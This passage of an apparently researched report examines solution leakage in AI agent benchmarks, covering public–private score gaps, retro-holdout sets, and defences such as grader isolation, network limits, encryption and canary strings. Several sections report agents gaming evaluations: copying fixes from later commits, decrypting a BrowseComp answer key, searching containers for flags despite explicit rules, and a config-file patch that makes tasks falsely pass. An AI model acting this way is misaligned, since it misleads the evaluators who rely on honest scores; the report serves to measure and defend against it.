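Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z. If the model's true success rate is the same on both splits, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so evaluators usually treat a value outside that range as a sign of a real difference.

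If a model scores 62% on the public split and 50% on the private one, with 100 tasks in each, the standard error of the 12-point gap is 7.0 points and z is about 1.7, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400 tasks in each split, the standard error falls to 3.5 points and z rises to about 3.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

Maintainers can work out in advance how many tasks they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d at the usual 5% threshold, each split needs about

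n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

tasks, where 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. For a 10-point gap near a success rate of 50%, this gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 390 tasks per split. Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks.

| Tasks in each split | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection (scores near 50%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
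| 100 | 20 points |
| 390 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

If τ-bench's maintainers had kept another 50 airline tasks private, comparing public and private scores would probably have missed the leak in the few-shot agent, because copying from five random demonstrations could raise its public score by at most 10 points on average.

Running the model more times helps only a little, because part of the error comes from which tasks happened to be in each split. A sanitised run avoids that part of the error by using the same tasks twice, so it can detect much smaller effects.

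### Unequal difficulty

A gap between public and private scores may be unrelated to leaked solutions even when it is far too large to be due to chance. If the private tasks are harder, a model that has never seen the solutions will also score lower on them, and adding more tasks will only give a more precise estimate of the difference in difficulty.

The best way to match the difficulty of public and private tasks is to write all the tasks first and then choose at random which ones to publish. Any remaining difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error already covers. This is harder with tasks taken from software projects, because a public task's folder may contain later commits that include the fix for a private task from the same project. The maintainers would have to assign whole projects at random, and with only a dozen on each side, one split could easily get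 the harder projects. Later changes can also undo the match. If maintainers repair unfair tasks only in the public split, public scores will rise for a reason unrelated to leakage.

When tasks can no longer be randomly assigned to the public and private sets, researchers can compare the sets' difficulty by having people attempt both. Similar human success rates are some evidence of equal difficulty, but human testing is expensive for long tasks, and the same tasks aren't always hard for both people and models.

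Evaluators can also use a reference model that couldn't have seen the solutions, since any gap in its scores must come from difficulty or chance. If r₁ and r₂ are its scores on the two splits, the adjusted gap is

(p₁ − p₂) − (r₁ − r₂).

Suppose the model that scored 62% and 50% attempted 400 tasks in each split, and a reference model scored 40% and 35% on the same tasks. The adjusted gap is 12 − 5 = 7 points. Each gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the standard error of their difference is about 4.9 points, and z drops from 3.4 to 1.4. This calculation treats the two gaps as independent, but both models attempted the same tasks, so the true error is usually smaller. Evaluators can estimate it by comparing the models task by task.

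A model from before the benchmark's release can be used to measure the difference in difficulty between public and private tasks only if it runs in a clean environment. If it can read leaked solutions during the run, subtracting its public-private score gap from the tested model's gap removes some of the leak's effect along with the difference in difficulty.

Old models are also weak, which can hide a difference in difficulty. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, give the example of a primary-school pupil who takes two maths tests. One covers every school year, while the other covers the earlier years and then jumps to university level. The pupil gets about the same score on both because the questions that differ are all too hard for them. An older student would find the second test much harder.

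### Two matched test sets from 2024

Most benchmarks never had a private split. In 2024, two teams tried to build one afterwards by writing new questions that closely resembled the public ones.

Haimes and colleagues at Apart Research call such a set a retro-holdout. They built one for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular false beliefs. They covered only the questions about common misconceptions that TruthfulQA's makers hadn't selected for fooling an early version of GPT-3. That version was no longer available, so nobody could select new questions the same way.

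The team wrote the new questions without help from language models, basing them on examples drawn from the original set. It then tried to tell the two sets apart in four ways:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release answered both sets. Their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, within the margin of error.
- A small language model, trained to say which set a question came from, was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
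- A statistical test compared how similar in meaning the questions were.
- People saw three questions and picked the one from the new set. They were right in 31.3% of 230 attempts, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Haimes and colleagues tested twenty models, and some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

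They conclude that any statistically significant gap must come from some form of "evaluation gaming", by which they mean any process that raises benchmark scores above real performance. This conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a difference between two sets doesn't prove that they are the same. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difficulty comparison was 7 to 8 points, so the new questions could have been several points harder without the comparison showing a significant difference. This could account for much of an 8-point gap, but probably not for a 16-point gap.

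The other team, at Scale AI, studied GSM8k, a set of primary-school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* how human writers produced a matching set called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks. The team then discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

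Zhang and colleagues also used human annotators to check how closely GSM1k matches GSM8k. Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GSM1k therefore doesn't look harder, although the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.4 problems if we treat the two results as independent. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also did about equally well on both sets, but they are weak enough for the pupil's problem to apply.

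The largest drops from GSM8k to GSM1k were about 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even models with a clear gap could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

The prompts included five worked examples from GSM8k's training set. These weren't test problems, but they could have given the model an advantage on GSM8k by showing it the benchmark's style. When Zhang and colleagues used examples from elsewhere, the general pattern held.

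Haimes and colleagues ran their own similarity tests on the 50 GSM1k problems that Scale had published, and the problems failed two of them. The model they trained could distinguish these problems from those in GSM8k slightly better than chance, and the comparison of meanings gave a p-value of 3.0%, below their 5% cut-off. Their own set had narrowly passed the same comparison, at 6.7%. But 50 problems are a small sample of GSM1k, and a recognisable difference in style doesn't necessarily make a problem harder.

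The two studies found different results for the leading models. GPT-4 had a gap of 11 points on TruthfulQA but little or none on GSM8k. The difference in subject probably explains some of this. A strong model can solve primary-school maths problems without having memorised them, so memorisation adds little to its score. Working out whether a popular belief is false is harder without having read about it.

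### SWE-Bench Pro's public and private sets

SWE-Bench Pro had private tasks from the start. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and scores published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Tasks and scores withheld |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scores published |

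The designers intended the held-out set to mirror the public one and kept it to check for overfitting. It would give the more informative comparison, but an imperfect one, because the two sets come from different repositories. However, Scale Labs will not publish held-out results on the public leaderboards, according to its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page.

The commercial set wasn't meant to be equally hard, and Scale Labs describes it as harder. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of navigating company codebases. Scale Labs also presents the drop as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. Both explanations may be true, but we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributes.

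Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied the commercial scores from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. The table shows the four models for which Scale used the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both sets. The z values come from the formula above.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points | 2.9 |
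| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points | 4.5 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points | 1.4 |

These values of z are too high if tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. They probably do, since Deng and colleagues found that every model solved less than 10% of the tasks from some projects, while some models solved more than half of the tasks from others. A standard correction multiplies the variance of each score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per project and ρ is the correlation between them. The public set has about 66 tasks per project and the commercial set about 15. With a correlation of only 0.05, z falls from 2.9 to about 1.8 for Muse Spark 1.1 and from 4.5 to 2.9 for GPT-5.4. The 731 public tasks therefore provide less evidence than 731 independent tasks would, because they come from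 only 11 projects.

The gaps also don't match the effect of the one leak that researchers have measured separately. When Gupta and colleagues removed later commits from the public tasks, Opus 4.6 lost about twice as many points as GPT-5.4, yet its public–private gap is less than a third of GPT-5.4's. The two teams used different scaffolds, so the leak may have had a different effect in Scale's runs. Still, someone guessing from the gaps which model had copied more would probably have chosen GPT-5.4.

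Older results on the same leaderboards are even easier to misread, because the public and commercial runs may have had different limits. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial set, a gap of 33.6 points. Under tighter limits of 50 turns and a $2 cost, Deng and colleagues measured only 17.6% for the same model on the same public tasks. The limits on the commercial run are less clear, but Scale Labs compares Claude Opus 4.1's commercial score with its public score under the tighter limits, which suggests that the commercial runs used them too. If Sonnet 4's did, the gap under equal limits is 8.5 points, and the other 25 come from the looser limits on the public run.

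A weak reference model such as GPT-4o wouldn't settle the matter. Its score fell only from 4.9% under the tighter limits to 3.6% on the commercial set. Subtracting this 1.3-point gap would barely change the results for stronger models, but the gap may understate the difference in difficulty, because a model that fails almost every task can't lose many points on harder ones.

Faulty tasks can also create a gap. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the public set. An automated review, confirmed by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some broken tasks reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones.

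Suppose broken tasks always fail, and they make up 30% of one split and 40% of another. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks would score 56% on the first split and 48% on the second. The 8-point gap would come entirely from the different shares of broken tasks.

### A leak without a gap

The comparison so far has assumed that the private tasks are free of leakage. That assumption fails if the maintainers package them the same way as the public ones.

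Let s be the model's true success rate, f the share of tasks with a reachable solution and u the chance that the model uses one, as before. If the two splits are equally hard, test-time leakage produces a gap of

(f₁u₁ − f₂u₂)(1 − s),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the public and private splits. The gap depends only on the difference between the two leaks.

In the earlier example, leaked solutions raised a model's score from 40% to 49%. Suppose the 49% is its score on the public tasks. If the private tasks have no leak, its private score is 40%, and the 9-point gap equals the inflation in the public score. If the private tasks leak half as often, the private score is 44.5%, and the gap is only half the inflation. If both splits leak equally, the model scores 49% on both, so there is no gap even though both scores are 9 points too high.

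The commercial tasks in SWE-Bench Pro could easily have the same leak as the public ones. Deng and colleagues describe one procedure for building the environments of all their tasks. If it left later commits in the commercial images, as it did in the public ones, an agent could copy a start-up's fix from those commits, even though the start-up's code has never been public and neither a web search nor training data would supply the fix.

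A leak during the run and a gap in the scores can therefore occur in any combination.

| | Public score clearly higher | Scores about equal |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions leak during the run | The public tasks' solutions are on the web and the private ones aren't | Both splits' container images contain the fix |
| No leak during the run | The private tasks are harder, or the model trained on the public ones | The splits are equally hard and the model solves the tasks itself |

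Equal scores also do not rule out a leak that affects only the public tasks. The private tasks may be easier, which would offset the inflation in the public scores, or the splits may be too small to show it. The model may also ignore the solutions, or copy them only on tasks it could have solved anyway.

How much the comparison reveals depends on where the solution is. Solutions copied to public websites or memorised in training normally exist only for released tasks. Demonstrations taken from the public split, like those in τ-bench's few-shot agent, also wouldn't contain a private task's own solution. These leaks should produce a gap between public and private scores if the effect is large enough. Other leaks come with the task or the harness, such as commits in a container image, answers in a configuration file, error messages that print the expected value and instructions that describe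 the reference patch. Maintainers usually build both splits with the same tools, so these leaks are likely to affect both. A small public–private gap is therefore weak evidence against leakage from packaged solutions, even when the private tasks have been kept secret.

### Finding the cause of a gap

When there is a gap, a sanitised run can help to show whether solutions leaked during the evaluation. It is most useful on both splits. In the simplest cases, with equal difficulty in the first two rows, the scores would look like this:

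| Cause | Public, original | Public, sanitised | Private, original | Private, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in the public tasks only | 62% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same leak in both splits | 62% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Training, tuning or harder private tasks | 62% | 62% | 50% | 50% |

Real cases may combine these causes. If removing the solutions lowered the public score from 62% to 53% and left the private score at 50%, the leak would account for about 9 points of the original 12-point gap. The remaining 3 points could come from another cause or from chance, since a gap that small is within the margin of error for all but very large benchmarks.

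A gap that survives a sanitised run may still come from memorised solutions. Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k's test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the test problems tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.36.

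The Llemma models are one exception. They assigned the GSM8k problems very high probability, and their developers had reported a few of the problems in the training data, yet the models had almost no gap. So contamination doesn't always raise a score. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL is another exception. It had one of the largest gaps but assigned the problems relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have passed on the correct reasoning for GSM8k problems even if the model was never trained on the problems themselves. That would be training contamination by something close to a gold trajectory, and a search for copied test questions would miss it.

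A model can also score higher on public tasks than on private ones without having been exposed to any test task or solution. If developers try several prompts, tools or versions of a model and keep whichever gets the best public score, they will favour choices that happen to suit the public tasks. Zhang and colleagues list this as a possible cause of the gaps they found.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) looks for a similar effect in coding agents. It introduces SWE-bench-Live, a regularly updated benchmark with some tasks from the repositories used in SWE-bench and 1,103 from other repositories. The best agent solved 22.96% of the tasks from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of the tasks from the others, even though the other repositories were generally smaller and simpler. The paper suggests that developers may have tuned their agents to SWE-bench's repositories, perhaps unintentionally.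 That is plausible, but the difference could also be chance, because detecting a 4-point gap at these success rates would take about 1,560 tasks in each group.

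## Which defences keep solutions away from the model?

Evaluators who find a leak can clean the tasks and run them again, but keeping solutions away from the model from the start is less work. This requires several defences, because each one prevents only some kinds of leak. Blocking the network, for example, doesn't help when the solution is already in the prompt.

| Defence | Route it closes | What it leaves open |
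|---|---|---|
| Adding solutions and tests only for scoring | Task files | History, the web, the prompt |
| Cutting the project history | Later commits | Fixed copies in installed software or online |
| Network limits | Public hosting | Approved services that also carry the fix |
| Demonstrations from a separate training split | Few-shot prompts | Every other route |
| Less informative feedback | Error messages | Repeated guessing against the score |
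| Encryption and canary strings | Accidental training contamination | Anyone, or any agent, that uses the key |
| Instructions not to cheat | None completely | Every route, if the model ignores them |
| Private tasks | Public hosting, training on released tasks | Solutions inside the container |

### Storing solutions where the agent can't read them

Reference files can be stored separately from the agent's files, because only the grader needs them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks that agents carry out on remote virtual machines. Each task has four folders. One holds the input files, one holds the software, and one is the only place where the agent can write. The fourth holds the reference files, which only the grader can see.

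Keeping reference files off the machine during the run is safer than putting them in a hidden folder, which depends on permissions to protect them. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), the harness copies the grading scripts and reference answers into the container after the agent has stopped. This takes little extra work, but anything the agent left in the container is still there. A program running in the background could read the answers as they arrive, so the harness has to stop every process before copying them.

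Harbor (2026), the harness for Terminal-Bench tasks, now offers a stricter option that runs the grader in a second container. It copies over only the files that the task's author has listed, so the grader can't inspect anything else, including running processes. If a task asks for a working web server, the author has to either find another way to check it or grade it in the original container.

In repair experiments by Wang and colleagues, patches mostly held on benchmarks that isolated the grader from the agent, which supports separating the two. This is only indirect evidence about leaked solutions, because most of the exploits attacked the grader rather than copying an answer.

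Solutions also have to be kept out of the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues built HAL so that scaffolds could run in an environment completely separate from the benchmark's infrastructure. That couldn't stop the leak in τ-bench's few-shot agent, because the agent itself contained the test examples. Terminal-Bench added automatic checks for misconfiguration after similar problems in submitted agents, and it now requires a transcript of every successful attempt. A transcript can expose an agent that produces a finished solution without investigating the task, even if its developers encrypted the solution.

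Hiding the reference solution makes no difference if the answer is already well known. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task in the benchmark AutoLab that asks for a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best known network, which has 60 comparisons, is public. The agent submitted this published design and received full marks, and its transcript shows no sign that it searched for a design of its own. To prevent this, the task's author would have to choose a problem without a published optimum.

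### Cutting the project history

For tasks based on old software bugs, evaluators can replace a project's history with a single commit, as Jain did. Jain's harness restored the original history only for scoring, so tests that depended on it still worked.

Reducing the repository to a single commit also removes the older commits, whereas Gupta and colleagues removed only the later ones. Their method keeps more of a programmer's normal working conditions, but it is easier to get wrong because an agent may still find a later commit that the clean-up missed. A single commit is safer unless the benchmark is meant to test how well agents use a project's history. Some models' scores fell under both methods, although Jain also restricted the network.

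The rest of the container can also show that a fix exists. One of Jain's examples is a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. The container image had a copy of jq from after the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the fix. To prevent this, whoever builds the image has to install software from before the fix, which can be difficult for old projects whose dependencies are no longer available.

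### Limiting the network

A network limit can be an allow-list, which permits only approved addresses, or a blocklist, which blocks only known bad ones. An allow-list like Jain's, which permitted only package services, is stronger, but Zarov and colleagues found that the model can still get the solution through an approved service.

An allow-list that short would make a web-research benchmark impossible, so evaluators of these benchmarks rely on blocklists. According to the changelog of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's checks flagged 11 BrowseComp problems that a group of cooperating agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic added the leaked pages to its blocklist and reran the 11 problems, and the agents still solved eight. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

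The leaks therefore made little difference to that score, at least among the cases Anthropic caught. But a blocklist covers only the pages someone has already found. In the single-agent results, an improved detection method flagged three unintended solutions that the original had missed.

Both kinds of limit make the test less realistic. Programmers look up documentation and old discussions, and a company choosing a coding agent may want to know how well it works with full web access. Jain accepts this and recommends strict limits only for benchmarks built from old public code. With private code, the agent can search freely because the fix isn't online.

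Terminal-Bench has kept the internet open, but a language-model judge reads every successful attempt, and any that used an online solution scores zero. Submitters can dispute the judge's decision. This preserves realistic working conditions, but judges can miss a lot of lookups. For benchmarks built from public code, evaluators could test models with and without internet access and publish both scores, at roughly twice the cost.

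### Keeping answers out of prompts and feedback

Demonstrations need the same care as test tasks. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) argue that developers shouldn't post few-shot examples online in plain text, and should write new ones if a model may have seen the old ones in training. They worried that familiar examples would make a few-shot test unrepresentative. The τ-bench leak was a different problem because the demonstrations included test tasks. The remedy is to take demonstrations only from a training split that isn't used for scoring.

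Setting tasks aside makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. If τ-bench's maintainers set aside 10 of the 50 airline tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% would rise from 7.1 to 7.9 percentage points. Writing 10 new tasks instead would avoid this, and Jacovi and colleagues consider few-shot examples relatively cheap to produce.

Demonstrations and tests that start in separate splits can still overlap later, because developers edit both. An automatic comparison at each release would catch this if any match blocked the release until a person had reviewed it. The comparison has to include the tasks that evaluators score, which for τ-bench's successor usually means the "base" split and not just the test split.

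Feedback during the run needs limits too. If a task has ten possible answers and the agent can try again after each failure, it will find the right one by the tenth attempt without understanding the question. A numerical score reveals more than a pass or fail result, because it also shows whether a guess was close. Shao and colleagues cite EdgeBench, which reports that agents reconstructed hidden targets from feedback while the benchmark was being built.

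A harness can report what is wrong with the agent's input without printing the expected value, and it can withhold the score until the end. But programmers normally see which tests failed and why, so an agent without any feedback has a harder and less natural task. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent run one set of tests freely and score the agent on a different set.

### One task from build to score

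Suppose a benchmark's makers choose a bug in an open-source calendar program that shifts events by an hour when the clocks change. The program's developers fixed the bug in a later commit and added a test for it.

The makers copy the files from just before the fix and give them a new history with a single commit. They install the other software the calendar program needs and check that none of it includes a newer copy of the program. Then they build the container image, keeping the developers' patch and new test in folders that the build doesn't read.

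Next, the makers check that the task works. In Harbor, the oracle solution has its own folder, and an "oracle agent" copies it into a container at runtime and executes it. The new test should fail on the original code and pass once the solution has run. The makers then delete this container because it contains the answer.

Before the first run, evaluators open a fresh container with the agent's permissions and search it for the solution patch and the test. They also search the complete prompt, including any demonstrations that the scaffold adds.

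For the evaluation, the harness starts another fresh container. The agent gets the bug report and can run the program's existing tests. It can download packages from approved services, but not the calendar program, whose later releases contain the fix. It never receives the new test or any message about it.

When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness stops the container and copies the changed source files to a second container, which has a clean copy of the calendar program and the new test. The agent's background processes aren't running there, so they can't read the test or change the result.

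But the agent's code still runs alongside the test and could interfere with it. Wang and colleagues show how a nine-line configuration file, submitted in a patch, can make almost every SWE-bench task appear to pass. The harness should therefore refuse such files or replace them with the originals.

After a run, the harness saves the score and the transcript. If the agent succeeded, the transcript contains a working solution and the steps that led to it, so it is a new gold trajectory. The benchmark's makers have to protect it as they do the developers' original patch. Even then, the model may remember that patch from training.

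### Encryption and canary strings

Encryption can keep published test data and transcripts out of training sets. Jacovi and colleagues recommend putting test files in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it, so researchers can open the archive but programs that collect training text get only scrambled data. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some of these programs unpack files automatically. A licence that forbids altered copies should discourage people from reposting the contents in plain text.

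HAL also distributes its agent logs as encrypted downloads, with public instructions for decrypting them, according to *TAU-bench Airline*. This is a sensible precaution because Liu found complete gold sequences in many of HAL's airline records.

Jacovi and colleagues designed the encryption method for people who want to keep test data clean, and they say it won't stop anyone who wants to cheat. It also offers little protection during a run, because an agent with a command line can follow the decryption instructions if it can reach the key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that the model did this on BrowseComp.

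A secret key kept outside the agent's environment would prevent this. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that encryption depends on good key management and requires extra computation. Someone has to decide who gets the key and replace it if it leaks.

A canary string is a long random identifier that benchmark makers put in every file. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. *BetterBench* (2024) describes a second use, identifying developers whose models have trained on the benchmark. A model that can complete the string from its first few characters has almost certainly seen it before.

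Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, but it works only if every copy of the data includes it and every developer filters for it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests with a canary in every part. OpenAI nevertheless found in 2023 that contamination had made BIG-bench unusable for its evaluation, as Jacovi and colleagues point out. Neither work explains how the contamination happened. Someone may have copied tasks without the string, or OpenAI may not have filtered for it.

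A canary, a unique string placed in the solution file, doesn't stop an agent from reading the solution during a run, but it could make such access easier to detect. If the string appears in a transcript, the file's contents have reached the agent.

### Telling the model not to cheat

Evaluators can also forbid the model from looking up solutions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 models at the security company Dreadnode. The models were given 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, a command line and web access.

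Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three prompts. The first did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The severe prompt contained a list of forbidden actions, a notice that the evaluation was monitored and a threat of automatic failure.

A language-model judge read all 1,518 transcripts, and a program searched them for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. The judge reconsidered the cases the program found, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers counted attempts to cheat even if they failed. They excluded one run of 23 tasks in which Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without doing anything.

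| | No instruction | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Tasks with a forbidden web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Tasks with a search of the agent's own container for the flag or test files | 15 | 29 | 20 |

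The instructions clearly helped, and they took only a few lines of text. But eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe prompt. In seven cases under that prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the first column's 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. That probably overstates the inflation, since the models could have solved some of those tasks honestly. They calculate that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, since only 2 of its 10 passes were clean, but it had 9 clean passes under the standard prompt. A better estimate of the inflation across all models is about 6 or 7 points, the gap between the original pass rate and the clean pass rate under either warning.

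The severe prompt may also have discouraged some honest work. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks cleanly under the standard prompt and 14 under the severe one. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can change a model's result by about four tasks, so a drop of six is suggestive. But it is one of the largest drops among 22 models, and some large drops will occur by chance.

Searches inside the container didn't decline as web searches did. Seven models that hadn't searched there under the first prompt did so under the severe one. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected some of the cheating. Alternatively, the severe prompt may have shown the models where to look, because it named files such as solution.sh that might contain the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the numbers are small. Twelve of the 29 cases under the standard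 prompt came from Google's two models, one of which had unusually long sessions.

Instructions are worth including, but they affect only solutions that the model has to look for. Evaluators who want to know whether a model cheats by default also need a run without the instructions.

### Who holds private tasks, and how they get out

Keeping tasks private protects against models finding solutions on public websites and against training on a benchmark's released files. Sun and colleagues have published only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Another 1,017 are private, and 323 are awaiting quality checks.

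People besides the maintainers also know the private tasks. More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark, often by submitting projects they had already completed at work, so many of them presumably still have the solutions. Engineers and reviewers have handled the tasks too. The maintainers can limit access to the collection, but they can't easily control what contributors do with their own files.

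Benchmark maintainers have two main ways to test agents on private tasks. They can publish the questions and withhold the answers, so that developers run their own agents and submit the results. This costs the maintainers little, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that a developer can collect the questions and label them independently, perhaps without realising that they belong to a benchmark. The maintainers can instead run the agents themselves, which keeps the questions private too, but they then have to do the work of every evaluation and often pay for it.

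Developers may also decide not to submit to a leaderboard that hides the answers. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five datasets with such leaderboards and found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset but used its public development set instead of submitting to the leaderboard.

Repeated submissions can reveal hidden answers. If a leaderboard reports exact scores, a developer can change one answer, resubmit and see how the score changes. On a test with 100 yes-or-no questions, the developer could work out the whole answer key within 101 submissions.

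Agent tasks rarely have such simple answers, but a developer can still submit several times and report the best result. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 200 private tasks. Its score has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the best of ten submissions of the same agent will be about 5.4 points too high on average. Maintainers can prevent most of this by limiting the number of submissions, publishing every result and not showing which tasks the agent passed.

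Testing a closed model also exposes the tasks, because the maintainers have to send them to the provider's servers. Jacovi and colleagues recommend treating a task as compromised as soon as it reaches a provider that might train on it. The risk is greater for agents, because the provider receives every tool result and generates every action. After a successful run, the provider's logs contain a full solution as well as the question.

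Some providers promise not to train on certain data, as OpenAI has done for some uses of its API since March 2023. Maintainers can make such a promise a condition of testing, but they have no easy way to verify that the provider keeps it. Jacovi and colleagues would refuse to test a closed model without such a promise, which protects the tasks but leaves that model out of the comparison.

Their strict rule would also require maintainers to replace a task after running it once through any provider that gave no guarantee. That is unrealistic for Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks come from projects that took experts days or weeks. It is more practical to replace a task when its solution appears online, when a transcript escapes or when a provider without a guarantee has processed it several times. Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set periodically and retire old public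 ones. If they replaced all 150 public tasks each time, the current private pool would last six rounds.

### The case against secrecy

Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from correcting them. Reviewers could find the faulty tasks in τ-bench and SWE-Bench Pro only because they had access to them. There is no reason to expect private tasks to have fewer errors, and their maintainers have less outside pressure to look for errors.

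Secrecy also makes scores harder to reproduce. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* argues that hidden answers force researchers to rely on a central evaluator and make detailed error analysis difficult. If that evaluator's harness has a leak, nobody else may be able to find it.

Maintainers can publish a random sample of the tasks and keep the rest private, which lets reviewers estimate the quality of the private ones. For example, if reviewers found errors in 15% of 150 public tasks, the rate among the private ones would probably be between 9% and 21%. The estimate stops being valid once the maintainers correct the public tasks but not the private ones. Reviewers also can't use it to identify which private tasks are wrong.

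Maintainers can release private tasks after a delay, as Sun and colleagues intend to. Researchers can then check old results in detail. But by then, companies may have made decisions based on the scores, and the provider may have withdrawn the model, so nobody can repeat the evaluation.

Audited access would be quicker. An independent reviewer could read the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, check a sample of the answers, inspect the container images and repeat some of the runs. An audit costs money and adds another person who could leak the solutions, but it is the only one of these options that can find a faulty private task while the task is still in use.

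The survey also describes TRUCE, which uses protected hardware and cryptography to test a model without revealing the test data to the model's owner or the model to the benchmark's maintainers. This could keep test data out of the provider's logs. It wouldn't show whether the answer key is correct, so a person would still have to read the tasks.
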